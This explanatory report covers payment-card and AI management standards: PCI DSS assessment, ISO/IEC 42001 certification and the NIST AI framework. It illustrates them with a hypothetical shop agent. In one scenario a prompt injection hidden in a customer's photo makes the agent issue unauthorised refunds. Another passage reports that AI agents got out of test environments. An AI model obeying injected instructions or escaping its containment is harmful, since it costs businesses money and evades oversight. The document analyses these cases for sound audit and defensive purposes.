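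The second shop has more work to do. It must document and test its controls, analyse the risk at least once a year, and have senior management approve the documents. PCI DSS contains no ready-made tests for such controls, so the assessor devises them. For example, the assessor might try to alter a file in a running container and start an unsigned image, then check whether anyone receives an alert. A company that only fills in a self-assessment questionnaire cannot use this approach.

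Two assessors could reach different conclusions about either shop. Slides in PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0 Part 2 All About INFI* rule out business convenience and poor planning as grounds for a compensating control. One assessor may accept the first shop's contract as a constraint, while another may object that the shop chose the supplier. The second shop's read-only container prevents changes but doesn't necessarily produce an alert. One assessor may consider the objective met because nobody can change the files. Another may want an alert for the attempt, or may point out that an attacker who replaces the image changes the files in every container started from it.

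The Council published fuller guidance on both routes on 10 June 2026, more than four years after it introduced the customized approach. The Council says that an assessor who helped design a control is not allowed to assess it under either route, and that incomplete paperwork may prevent an assessor from validating a control. The guidance includes completed examples, which should reduce disagreements. Forvis Mazars' *PCI DSS* (2026), a summary by an accounting firm that sells PCI services, confirms that the guidance adds no requirements.

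### Weaknesses in the standards

An organisation can satisfy an assessor and still be insecure if the standard has gaps. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) looked for such gaps in three American standards. At least three researchers read each standard line by line, assuming that an organisation did exactly what the text said and nothing more. The team then consulted four experts on a third of the problems it found. Two worked for New York City's cyber defence agency, one represented a member organisation of the PCI Council, and one had helped write the electric grid standards.

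| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Shown to experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax information (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS 3.2 | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

"Confirmed" means that an expert had seen the problem in practice, and "plausible" means that it could occur somewhere. The researchers deliberately chose most of the serious problems for review, so the 73% confirmation rate may not hold for the other 99 problems. A single expert judged all the PCI DSS problems. Stevens and colleagues rank the grid standard as the strongest, but relative to its length, it had about five times as many problems as PCI DSS.

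Some of the problems came from new technology, including seven in the tax standard that involved cloud storage and five that involved portable devices. Others had nothing to do with technology. PCI DSS set no deadline for fixing flaws found in penetration tests, and an assessor told the researchers that organisations often put off the repairs, then assigned one or two people to finish them in the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Some PCI checks applied only to companies that had a particular wireless safeguard, so a company could avoid failing those checks by not having the safeguard.

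All four experts had seen auditors use these standards as line-by-line checklists, which supports the study's assumption of literal compliance, even though auditors are supposed to use judgment. The experts also pointed to extra defences that removed some of the problems. New York, for instance, encrypts whole tax records, although the standard doesn't protect every name in them. The study therefore shows what problems an organisation can have and still pass an audit, but not how often compliant organisations suffer breaches.

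### Tests of PCI scanners

Most online shops fill in a questionnaire and pay a company to scan their website from outside every quarter, with no on-site visit from an assessor. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested these scans by building a fake shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which an external scan could detect. They ordered scans from six services, four of them approved by the PCI Council, and fixed only what each service required until it passed the site.

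The services detected between 7 and 21 of the 29 flaws, and all six eventually passed the shop with serious ones remaining. Even the strictest service passed it with seven flaws. None detected that the shop accepted customers' passwords over an unencrypted connection. All six detected that anyone on the internet could connect to the shop's database, but only two required a fix. Price was a poor guide to quality, since a service costing $495 a year used the same scanning system as one costing $2,995 and produced the same results.

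Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 real websites that took card payments and found that 86% had at least one flaw serious enough to fail a scan. The most common flaw, on 63% of sites, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking whether anyone had altered them. More immediate dangers were rarer, with about 14% of sites allowing unencrypted connections and 5% leaving a database port open to the internet. The researchers assumed that these shops had passed a scan, because banks normally require one, but did not confirm it for each one. They also did not test on-site assessments, so their results apply only to the cheapest form of PCI assurance.

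A full assessment doesn't guarantee security either. Assessors certified the American retailer Target as compliant in September 2013, two months before thieves began stealing the details of 40 million cards.

### Evidence that controls work

A single failure like Target's is weak evidence of whether compliant organisations have fewer breaches on average. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, compared American hospitals that had attested to meeting a federal standard for electronic records with similar hospitals that had not. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not improve further the following year. Their accidental internal breaches rose at first and later fell, and attestation made no measurable difference to malicious acts by staff. Matching similar hospitals makes this better evidence than a simple count, although hospitals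 still chose when to attest.

Insurers' figures are more favourable. The British government runs a certification scheme called Cyber Essentials, which covers five basic technical areas, including firewalls and software updates. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. The controls probably don't account for the whole difference, because an organisation that chooses to get certified may be more careful in other ways.

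In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' security questionnaires with their claims. Organisations that "hardened" their systems, for instance by switching off unneeded services, were about five and a half times less likely to suffer an incident. Those that used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer one, and only if they used it for all remote and administrator access. The customers answered the questionnaires themselves and had reason to overstate their security.

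Marsh McLennan's modest result for multi-factor authentication was based on organisations. *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (Meyer et al., Microsoft, 2023) looked at individual accounts and found that it cut the risk of compromise by more than 99%. Both results can be true because an attacker may need only one unprotected account to get into a company. An auditor who checks a sample of accounts may therefore confirm that a good control exists and miss the unprotected account.

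### Capital One

In March 2019 a former Amazon engineer broke into the cloud systems of Capital One, an American bank, and copied data on about 106 million people, mostly from credit card applications. She sent requests that made a misconfigured firewall fetch temporary credentials from an internal Amazon service. Those credentials let her list and read the bank's stored files, which was access the firewall didn't need. The bank learned of the breach four months later from a stranger's email.

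The catalogues still lagged behind cloud computing, and none of the four frameworks required auditors to check whether outsiders could reach Amazon's credential service in this way. Amazon itself did not add a defence against such requests until November 2019. A more up-to-date catalogue might have prompted someone to check for this weakness.

But all four frameworks already called for limiting access to what each job requires and for monitoring logs. If the bank had limited the firewall account's access in this way, the stolen credentials would have been of little use. In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC found that the bank had failed to assess the risks effectively before moving to the cloud, and that its internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses there. The main failure was therefore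 in applying existing controls. A new cloud requirement would have helped only if someone had checked whether that firewall met it.

### The Delve allegations

Delve is an American start-up that sells software for passing audits such as SOC 2. In March 2026 an anonymous employee of one of its customers accused the company of writing auditors' tests and conclusions in advance for accounting firms to sign (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). The accusation relies largely on a spreadsheet that had been publicly accessible and linked to hundreds of customers' draft reports.

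Of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak, 493 contained the same sentence about security software. On its own, this proves little, because compliance software often supplies standard wording and small technology companies tend to use similar tools. It is harder to explain why all 259 Type 2 reports gave the same test results, including that the auditor could not test four controls. One of these was having cyber insurance. According to the reports, the auditor could not test it because there had been no security incidents, but an auditor could have asked to see the policy. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its system.

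Delve denied the accusation when customers asked about it, and published a statement that "no two audit reports are the same." According to deepdelver, it also told a customer that the drafts were only a starting point. Deepdelver compared several drafts with the final reports and found the same wording.

The text matches are the strongest evidence in the case, because deepdelver posted the files and anyone can repeat the search. If the files are genuine, they contradict Delve's statement and show that the reports came from a shared template. They do not show what evidence the accountants examined before signing or which of Delve's managers knew, so deepdelver relies on inference and customers' accounts for those points.

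The accounting profession's main check on such work is peer review. American firms that issue SOC 2 reports normally have another firm inspect a sample of their work every three years, and the sample must include reports on service providers. The reviewers can pass the firm, pass it with deficiencies or fail it. A reviewer who compared two of the leaked reports would probably notice the identical conclusions, but one who read a single report might not. A firm could also issue hundreds of reports between reviews.

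The Delve case is about audit quality, which newer criteria alone would not fix. If the AICPA added a criterion on containers or AI, anyone generating reports from a template could just add that the auditor had tested it and found no exceptions.

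## ISO/IEC 42001: what it requires and what its certificate covers

An honest audit against ISO/IEC 42001 can establish a good deal about how an organisation manages AI, but the auditor could complete it without ever using the organisation's chatbot.

ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December 2023, according to IEC (2023). Of its 51 pages, about twelve contain the requirements, four list the reference controls and 25 explain how to implement them.

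### What it shares with ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 have the same clause numbers and titles and much of the same text because both follow ISO's template for management system standards. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* reproduces the wording. An organisation works out its role (developing, selling or only using AI systems) and sets the boundary of its management system (clause 4). Its top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities (5), plan for risks (6), and provide staff, skills and documents (7). The organisation then carries out the plans (8), checks the results through monitoring, internal audits and management reviews (9), and corrects problems (10).

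The risk assessment and the choice of controls also work much as they do under ISO/IEC 27001, except that the organisation looks for risks to its AI objectives. It decides in advance which risks it will accept, and its managers approve whatever risk remains. Clause 6 sets no threshold, such as a maximum error rate, so two companies with the same chatbot could accept very different risks and both conform.

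| | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses 4 to 10 | Context, leadership, planning, support, operation, evaluation, improvement | The same |
| Consequences to assess | Those of losing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information | Those for the organisation, individuals and societies |
| Impact assessment | None | A separate process for AI systems |
| Reference controls | 93 | 38 |
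| Guidance on the controls | In a separate standard, ISO/IEC 27002 | In Annex B, which the organisation must consider |
| Statement of applicability | Required | Required |

The main addition is the AI system impact assessment, a formal, documented process for identifying how a system could affect individuals, groups and societies. A recruitment tool that wrongly rejects older applicants may cost the employer little, so the employer could rank this risk low in a risk assessment focused on its own objectives. The impact assessment starts with the effects on applicants, and the organisation can then use the results to estimate how serious each risk is.

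Companies that already hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate tend to carry over too much from that standard to ISO/IEC 42001. Savini (2026), in *Cyber security e AI*, describes the problems that auditors at the certification body DNV encounter. One of the most common in the first stage of the audit is that a company has listed threats to its information and equipment instead of risks to its AI objectives. Savini also mentions companies that limit the impact assessment to human rights and keep it separate from risk management.

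### The 38 reference controls

The headings in the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), give the subject of each control.

| Group in Annex A | Controls | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | The AI policy, its fit with other policies, its review |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles, reporting of concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Documentation of resources, data, tools, computing, people |
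| A.5 Impacts | 4 | Assessment process, its records, effects on individuals and groups, effects on society |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Development objectives and processes, specifications, design records, testing, deployment, monitoring, technical documentation, event logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Use in development, acquisition, quality, origin, preparation |
| A.8 Information for others | 4 | User documentation, external reporting, incidents, other information |
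| A.9 Use of AI | 3 | Processes and objectives for responsible use, intended use |
| A.10 Third parties | 3 | Division of responsibilities, suppliers, customers |

Most of these call for a policy, a process or a record. The controls on testing and monitoring deal most directly with what an AI system does. None of the headings mentions security, and AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an unsigned guide, explains that the standard leaves technical security controls to ISO/IEC 27001. But Annex A is not exhaustive, and an organisation must add any other controls its risks require. It could now take some from ISO/IEC 27090, the guidance on attacks against AI systems.

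### Drafting, companion standards and revision

The final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 is dated 22 September 2023, less than ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ISO/IEC held the last vote between 6 October and 1 December. The committee and enquiry stages came before the final draft, so most of the structure and controls probably predate ChatGPT. The vocabulary certainly does, because the standard takes its terms from the July 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989.

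The standard's introduction gives three reasons why AI may need special management. AI systems can make decisions that nobody can explain, their developers build them from data instead of writing rules, and some keep learning while in use. These concerns fit the credit-scoring and fraud-detection models of 2022 well. But a chatbot that runs on a supplier's model today often learns nothing permanent from its conversations, and its behaviour changes mainly when the supplier changes the model.

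Two companion standards followed in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on when and how to carry out an impact assessment and what to record. ISO/IEC 42006 is for certification bodies and supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). Accreditation bodies, which approve certification bodies, can use it to test whether those bodies are competent (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that a new certification market needed specific criteria for auditors' competence.

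The first certificates were issued before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so their auditors worked without its rules. Savini lists six standards that ISO/IEC 42006 refers auditors to. They cover terminology, the AI life cycle, impact assessment, risk management, data quality and bias, but not attacks, so an auditor who had studied all six might still know little about prompt injection.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not appear to be under revision. AI Era reported in early 2026 that no revision or amendment was planned for that year, and the European edition of March 2026, listed in Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), adopts the 2023 text. DIN's *Information technology* gives October 2025 as the start of a second amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, which covers terminology. But ISO/IEC 42001 cites the 2022 edition of that standard by date, so a later edition would not apply until someone updated the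 reference.

### Certifying a customer-service agent

Suppose an online furniture shop called Fennel wants a certificate for its AI customer-service agent, which answers questions about orders and can change delivery dates. The agent runs on a language model that Fennel rents from a supplier. Real companies already seek certificates for such products. Loyalty Juggernaut (2026), which sells software for customer loyalty schemes, announced in September that BSI had certified the management system behind its line of AI agents.

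Fennel first defines the scope as "AI-supported customer service for the online shop", which leaves out a program that its personnel department uses to sort job applications. Real scope statements can be much broader. ACM Cert's *Certificato N. IT26-08316* (2026), issued to the Italian consultancy EY Advisory, has a scope statement that starts with activities ranging from designing AI systems to monitoring and improving them. The certificate also gives the date of the firm's statement of applicability.

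For the impact assessment, Fennel's staff consider how the agent could harm customers. It might give wrong advice about fixing a bookcase to a wall, reveal someone else's address, or serve people worse if they write poor English. Fennel decides to accept wrong answers about deliveries in up to 3% of conversations but no disclosure of addresses.

It then chooses controls on testing, monitoring, event logs, suppliers and information for users. It adds a control of its own, which lets the agent open only the logged-in customer's orders. It omits the control on preparing data because it doesn't train the model, and records that reason.

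The table covers the audit of Fennel's documents (stage 1), the audit of its practice (stage 2) and the yearly surveillance. The last column marks where the auditor checks only a process.

| Step | Fennel's evidence | What the auditor checks | Process or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Written boundary | Whether it fits Fennel's activities and role | Process only |
| Impact assessment | Completed assessment | Whether Fennel considered individuals, groups and society | Process only |
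| Risk assessment | Criteria and ranked risks | Whether the method is consistent and managers accepted the remaining risk | Process only |
| Choice of controls | Statement of applicability | Whether Fennel justified its choices | Process only |
| Testing | Answers to 500 sample questions | Whether Fennel set suitable measures and acted on the results | Behaviour, through Fennel's own tests |
| Monitoring | Logs and complaints | Whether staff review them and respond | Past behaviour, through Fennel's records |
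| Internal audit and management review | Reports and minutes | Whether they took place and led to corrections | Process only |
| Surveillance | A year of changes and incidents | Whether the system still operates and Fennel has dealt with earlier findings | Mostly process, with some records of behaviour |

A good auditor can learn a lot from the test results. If the agent got 15 of the 500 questions wrong, it barely met Fennel's 3% limit. At 10,000 conversations a week, that rate would mean 300 wrong answers, and the auditor could ask how Fennel decided this was acceptable. The auditor could also ask whether any of the 500 questions came from people trying to trick the agent. Savini lists the measures used to validate AI systems among the most common problems in stage 2.

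Savini argues that the audit mainly examines the AI systems, more than the management system around them. The same slides state that the certificate does not certify the product or service. Both can be true because an auditor can examine Fennel's records about the agent closely without vouching for the agent's next answer. Sartoretto (2025), writing for Canada's accreditation body in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, also contrasts the standard with an assessment of a single tool.

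### Three changes after certification

Six months after the audit, the supplier replaces the model. The new one writes better English but promises refunds that Fennel doesn't offer. Clause 8 requires Fennel to repeat its risk assessment after significant changes, but Fennel decides which changes are significant. It will probably notice the problem if it reruns its 500 questions before switching, but if it treats the update as routine maintenance, it will hear about the refunds from customers. Its control on suppliers helps only if the supplier agrees to announce updates. The auditor may learn of the change another six months later, and the certificate remains valid in the meantime.

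Fennel then gives the agent a payment tool so that it can refund up to $200 without a person's approval. The management system works better here because Fennel plans the change itself and can hardly call it insignificant. Fennel has to reassess the risks and the impact on customers, and the auditor can record a nonconformity if it doesn't. But ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require human approval for payments or a limit on refunds, so Fennel could do the reassessment and still decide that neither is necessary. The certificate would still read "AI-supported customer service", so a customer comparing it with last year's couldn't tell that the agent can now issue refunds.

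Finally, a shopper uploads a photo of a damaged table with an instruction to the agent, in small lettering in one corner, to approve the maximum refund. The prompt injection works, other people copy it, and over a weekend the agent pays out 60 refunds totaling $12,000.

A missed access review is a finding even if nobody misuses an account, but here the auditor might have nothing to report even though the attackers took $12,000. Fennel could still conform if it had considered prompt injection, chosen reasonable controls and accepted the remaining risk, and if it then investigated the attack and corrected the weakness. A note to the standard's definition of a control states that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect." Prompt injection has been publicly known since 2022, so an auditor who knew about it would have stronger grounds for a nonconformity if Fennel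 had never considered it.

Oracle supports this kind of standard, arguing that companies need a repeatable management system, rather than ad hoc checklists, to keep pace with technology. Oracle helped write ISO/IEC 42001, and its American company holds a certificate, so it has an interest in the standard's reputation. The payment tool example still supports its argument. A checklist written for the chatbots of 2023 might have covered accuracy and politeness but missed refunds, whereas the standard's requirement to reassess significant changes applied without any new wording.

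The argument is weaker for the other two events. The general clauses applied to both, but they left Fennel to decide whether a new model mattered and to find out about prompt injection. A company that did neither could have passed its audit if the auditor was no better informed. ISO/IEC 27001 certificates had the same weakness with cloud computing. The clauses age slowly because the details most likely to become outdated are in the company's own risk assessment and tests. A customer who wants to know whether those are current has to ask to see them.

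### How many certificates, and for which developers

ISO counted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for the first time in its survey for 2025. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), from the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates across all the standards surveyed. About 2.95 million of these are for the three most common standards, which cover quality, the environment and workplace safety. The remaining 330,000 or so are for ISO/IEC 42001 and every other standard in the survey, including ISO/IEC 27001, which had 96,709 a year earlier according to GlobalSTD's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013&2022 Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025).

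That is a very loose upper limit, and the real number is probably far lower. DNV had issued 46 certificates worldwide by 23 June 2026, according to Savini, but DNV is only one certifier. The official figures may also be incomplete, because GlobalSTD's statistics come from a global database that German certification bodies need not use, according to DAkkS's *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*.

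Among the large AI companies, Amazon has published the clearest certificate scope. In November 2024 AWS, its cloud business, announced a certificate covering four services: Bedrock (access to AI models), Q Business (a workplace assistant), and two tools, one that extracts text from documents and one that transcribes speech. Customers who used Amazon's other AI services could not rely on that certificate. AWS passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

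Less information is available about Anthropic's certificate. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates it to January 2025 and adds that IBM's Granite models were certified later. The handbook calls Anthropic's certificate the first, while Savini's slides say the first went to the consultancy Cognizant in December 2024. Neither claim can be right if Amazon's certificate came two months before Anthropic's. Anyone relying on Anthropic's certificate should read its scope statement first.

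Sources conflict on whether OpenAI was certified to ISO/IEC 42001 in mid-2026. StackPosture, a website that tracks suppliers' certificates, listed it as certified in June. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists only SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701 for its enterprise products. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists two more ISO/IEC standards, on cloud security and personal data in the cloud, but not ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI probably did not hold the certificate that summer, because its own lists are better evidence than a tracker. According to OpenAI's announcement, its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers information security management for its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu.

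Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that year that AI agents had got out of test environments. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not evidence that this can't happen. If a developer's certificate covers only finished products, the auditor doesn't examine the environments where researchers test unreleased models. If it also covers research, the auditor can ask for a risk assessment, test records and an incident-reporting procedure. But Annex A has no specific control on confining an agent during a test, and the standard doesn't require the auditor to check whether the agent can get out.

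## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its additions

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. An organisation that follows it does much of the work that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but needs no audit and gets no certificate. Congress ordered the framework in 2020, and NIST spent 18 months drafting it, with comments from government, industry and civil society, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024). NIST published it on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. Some laws have since cited the framework.

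NIST sorts the work into four functions. The last column applies them to Fennel, the imaginary furniture shop with the customer-service agent.

| Function | Aim | What Fennel might do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Build a culture of risk management | Name a manager who answers for the agent and can switch it off |
| Map | Understand the setting and find the risks | List what the agent can see and do, and whom its mistakes could hurt |
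| Measure | Assess, analyse or track those risks | Test the agent's answers and try to trick it |
| Manage | Rank the risks and act on them | Lower the refund limit, or decide to keep it |

NIST (2023) divides each function into categories and subcategories. The aim is an AI system with seven characteristics: roughly, reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness.

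### One subcategory of Measure

Under subcategory 2.7 of Measure, the organisation should evaluate how secure and resilient its AI system is and document the result.

Fennel could take this seriously and hire two testers for a week to attack the agent with 400 prompt injections, some hidden in photos of damaged furniture. Suppose 12 succeed. Once Fennel records the methods, the results and the model version, it has done what the subcategory describes.

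Fennel could still leave the weakness unfixed, because fixing it belongs under Manage, where Fennel may rank it below other problems and accept it. The subcategory doesn't specify a number of attacks or a pass mark, so ten attempts by the engineer who built the agent would also produce a documented evaluation. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that NIST does not specify how much risk is acceptable in any field. NIST does advise organisations to safely stop developing or using a system when, for example, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, but the organisation decides whether it has reached that point.

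Fennel could then tell customers that it "aligns with the NIST framework" even though no one had checked. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would at least ask to see the test results.

Some researchers have tried to fill this gap with scores. In *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024), an evaluator rates a company from 1 to 5 on statements such as whether it evaluates and documents security problems. The rating depends on how much of the framework the company covers, how robust its practices are and how varied its sources of input are. According to the paper, scoring involves a great deal of personal judgment, so two evaluators could rate Fennel differently.

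NIST has acknowledged several of these gaps. Its roadmap for the framework lists priorities for future work, including guidance on setting risk tolerances, standard methods for testing AI systems, and ways to measure whether the framework works.

### Profiles and an unfinished revision

NIST has extended the framework mainly through profiles, which adapt it to one use or technology. It released the Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT was released. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) reports that the profile identifies twelve risk areas and suggests more than 200 actions, each tied to one of the framework's four functions. The profile gives a company with a chatbot much more specific advice than the framework does, but the company can ignore any of the actions.

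The framework itself has not changed. In an AI Action Plan published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Removing them would not bring the framework closer to covering new technology such as AI agents. Fairness is one of the framework's seven characteristics, and the plan did not specify how much of the material on biased systems NIST should keep. The Generative AI Profile includes information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias among its risk areas, so it may no longer match the framework after the revision.

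In August 2026, NIST still described the revised version as "in progress." It appears not to have been published by early December, more than 16 months after the White House told NIST to delete references to three subjects, and version 1.0 remains the current text. Those deletions should not take that long, so NIST may be rewriting more than the White House asked for.

NIST has started two more profiles. The first applies a different document, NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST released this preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, ten months after a concept paper, and took comments until 30 January 2026. Executive Gov reported that a fuller public draft would follow in 2026.

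The draft consists largely of tables that give each security outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3. According to the National Law Review, where AI makes no difference, the tables state only that standard practices apply. NIST also urges organisations to include models and agents in their inventories. A company that inventories its containers by image could similarly list each type of agent and the model behind it, rather than every copy that runs for a few minutes.

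The other profile, for critical infrastructure such as power and water, is so far a two-page concept note dated 7 April 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) want the profile to help operators tell their suppliers what a trustworthy AI system must do. Their examples include agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested limits, and robots with fail-safe controls. They also mention the sector's need for deterministic behaviour, meaning the same input always produces the same output. That will be difficult for products built on language models, which often give different answers to the same question. Sheh and Stanley also ask operators which existing policies they would have to reinterpret for AI, much as assessors had to reinterpret "one primary function per server" for containers.

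### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on AI agents on 17 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three lines of work: helping industry write standards, supporting open-source protocols that agents use to communicate, and researching agents' security and identity.

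Identity matters because an agent may act for a person through that person's accounts. If Fennel's agent approves a refund using a manager's login, the log will record the manager as the approver. NIST published a concept paper on giving agents their own identities and permissions, with comments due by 2 April. A separate request for information on securing agents closed on 9 March. On 27 October NIST was still setting out principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second blog post in a series.

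The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told clients that none of this is binding but that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators and large buyers expect. The firm sells advice on responding to NIST, so it has reason to stress the frameworks' influence. Its claim is still reasonable, because many organisations already use the 2023 framework voluntarily.

So far, the initiative has produced little to assess an agent against. In July 2026, five months after the initiative launched, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed limits on what an agent may execute and communication between agents as subjects that security standards should address.

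### How an overlay adapts an existing control

Profiles mostly describe outcomes. To provide specific safeguards, NIST is writing overlays that adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue to AI. It published a concept paper on 14 August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI on 8 January 2026. Predictive AI means systems that forecast or classify, such as a tool that ranks job applicants.

In the outline, NIST (2026) explains that the drafters match known attacks on AI systems to controls in the catalogue, note which of those controls an organisation should already have, and adapt them. They can change a control's requirement, fill in a "parameter" (a blank that the catalogue leaves to the organisation), or add to the "discussion" (explanatory text beside the requirement).

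| Control | Existing requirement, in short | What NIST proposes for predictive AI | Part changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Allow only the access that a task needs | Apply this to models, data pipelines and AI agents too, and consider giving pipelines and services their own identities | Discussion |
| CM-04, impact analyses | Analyse changes before making them | Remember that a minor change of settings may greatly alter a model's behaviour, and include data pipelines and software libraries | Discussion |
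| RA-05, vulnerability scanning | Scan as often as the organisation decides | Scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk | Parameter and discussion |

One of the outline's two examples is a tool that screens job applications and learns from later hiring decisions. To satisfy AC-06, an agency might give the program that retrains the model its own account, which can read applications and interview results but not salaries or medical records. An attacker who took over that program would get much less data. The same principle would have limited the Capital One theft.

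The outline covers eleven sample controls and lists 48 more for possible inclusion. All eleven samples change the control's discussion, one also fills in a parameter, and none changes the requirement. Assessors who know SP 800-53 could therefore use such an overlay almost immediately. But if an assessor objected that all of an agency's pipelines share one account, the agency could reply that NIST only advises it to "consider" separate accounts. The assessor would then have to argue that the shared account breaks the general rule on least privilege, an argument assessors could already make without the overlay.

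The new parameter is more useful because an agency that adopted it would have to scan after replacing a model, and an assessor could compare the dates of the replacement and the scan. The agency would still decide which changes are significant, as an organization does under ISO/IEC 42001. A vulnerability scan also looks for known flaws in software, so it might find an outdated machine-learning library but not a model that ranks older applicants too low.

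NIST planned to publish the agent overlay last, after those for predictive AI, generative AI and AI developers. It intended to release a public draft of the predictive overlay by the fiscal quarter ending in June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. When NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, the project page still linked only to the concept paper and the January outline, and listed no draft overlay for agents.

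One argument for this order is that people have studied attacks on predictive models for longer. Another is that NIST wants to apply what it learns from the first overlays to the later ones. But companies are already giving agents access to email and payments. In the meantime, they can borrow from the predictive outline, since its text on least privilege already mentions AI agents.

### Faster documents on agents

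NIST moved faster when it did not have to fit its advice into a control catalogue. In mid-October 2026 it released practices for handling incidents with AI agents, together with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA (2026)). *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale (2026)) reports that the practices are voluntary and meant for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, especially models that are not yet released or have reduced safeguards. Fennel only rents a finished model, so it is not the intended reader.

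SP 800-61, the standard guide to responding to security incidents, is taking longer to update. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its 2 November report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still listed updating SP 800-61 as future work.

A week later NIST published a draft of its new taxonomy of attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026). A taxonomy gives each kind of attack a name, a definition and a place in a hierarchy, so that testers, suppliers and auditors can tell whether they mean the same thing. The draft also describes ways to limit the damage. According to NIST (2026), it concentrates on attacks against agents and has a separate index for them. Comments are open until 18 December.

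NIST's overlay team will also have to check the January outline against the new edition of the taxonomy, because the outline links every sample control to an attack in the 2025 edition. Like the container benchmarks, the taxonomy is easier to replace than a document that assessors use.

NIST is also trying to speed up formal standards by writing early drafts itself. In July 2026 it released a draft with templates for public documentation about AI systems and asked for comments by 16 September.

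### Measuring the gaps

Several researchers have tried to measure what the AI frameworks leave out. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) reported that the NIST framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed". That figure is not the share of all AI risks that NIST missed.

Five researchers adapted the method of Stevens and colleagues and read three documents line by line: the NIST framework, a British toolkit on AI and data protection, and a European self-assessment list for trustworthy AI called ALTAI. They recorded a "concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken security. They estimated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, then used both to sort the concerns into four levels of risk. Four industry experts reviewed a selection weighted towards the most serious concerns, and the researchers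 dropped those the experts rejected.

One paper identified 136 concerns, 78 of them in the NIST text. The largest group, with 32, involved processes that NIST had not fully defined. For example, NIST refers to "acceptable limits" without giving any, and calls for regular tracking without stating how often.

The 69.23% is supposed to be the share of these concerns that the researchers rated high or extremely high. Every concern is by definition a problem with the text, so the figure doesn't measure how many risks NIST handles well. A nearly perfect framework with one serious flaw would score 100%. The numbers are also inconsistent, as this table shows. The third column comes from the paper's detailed discussion of each document.

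| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share calculated from these counts | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| British toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |

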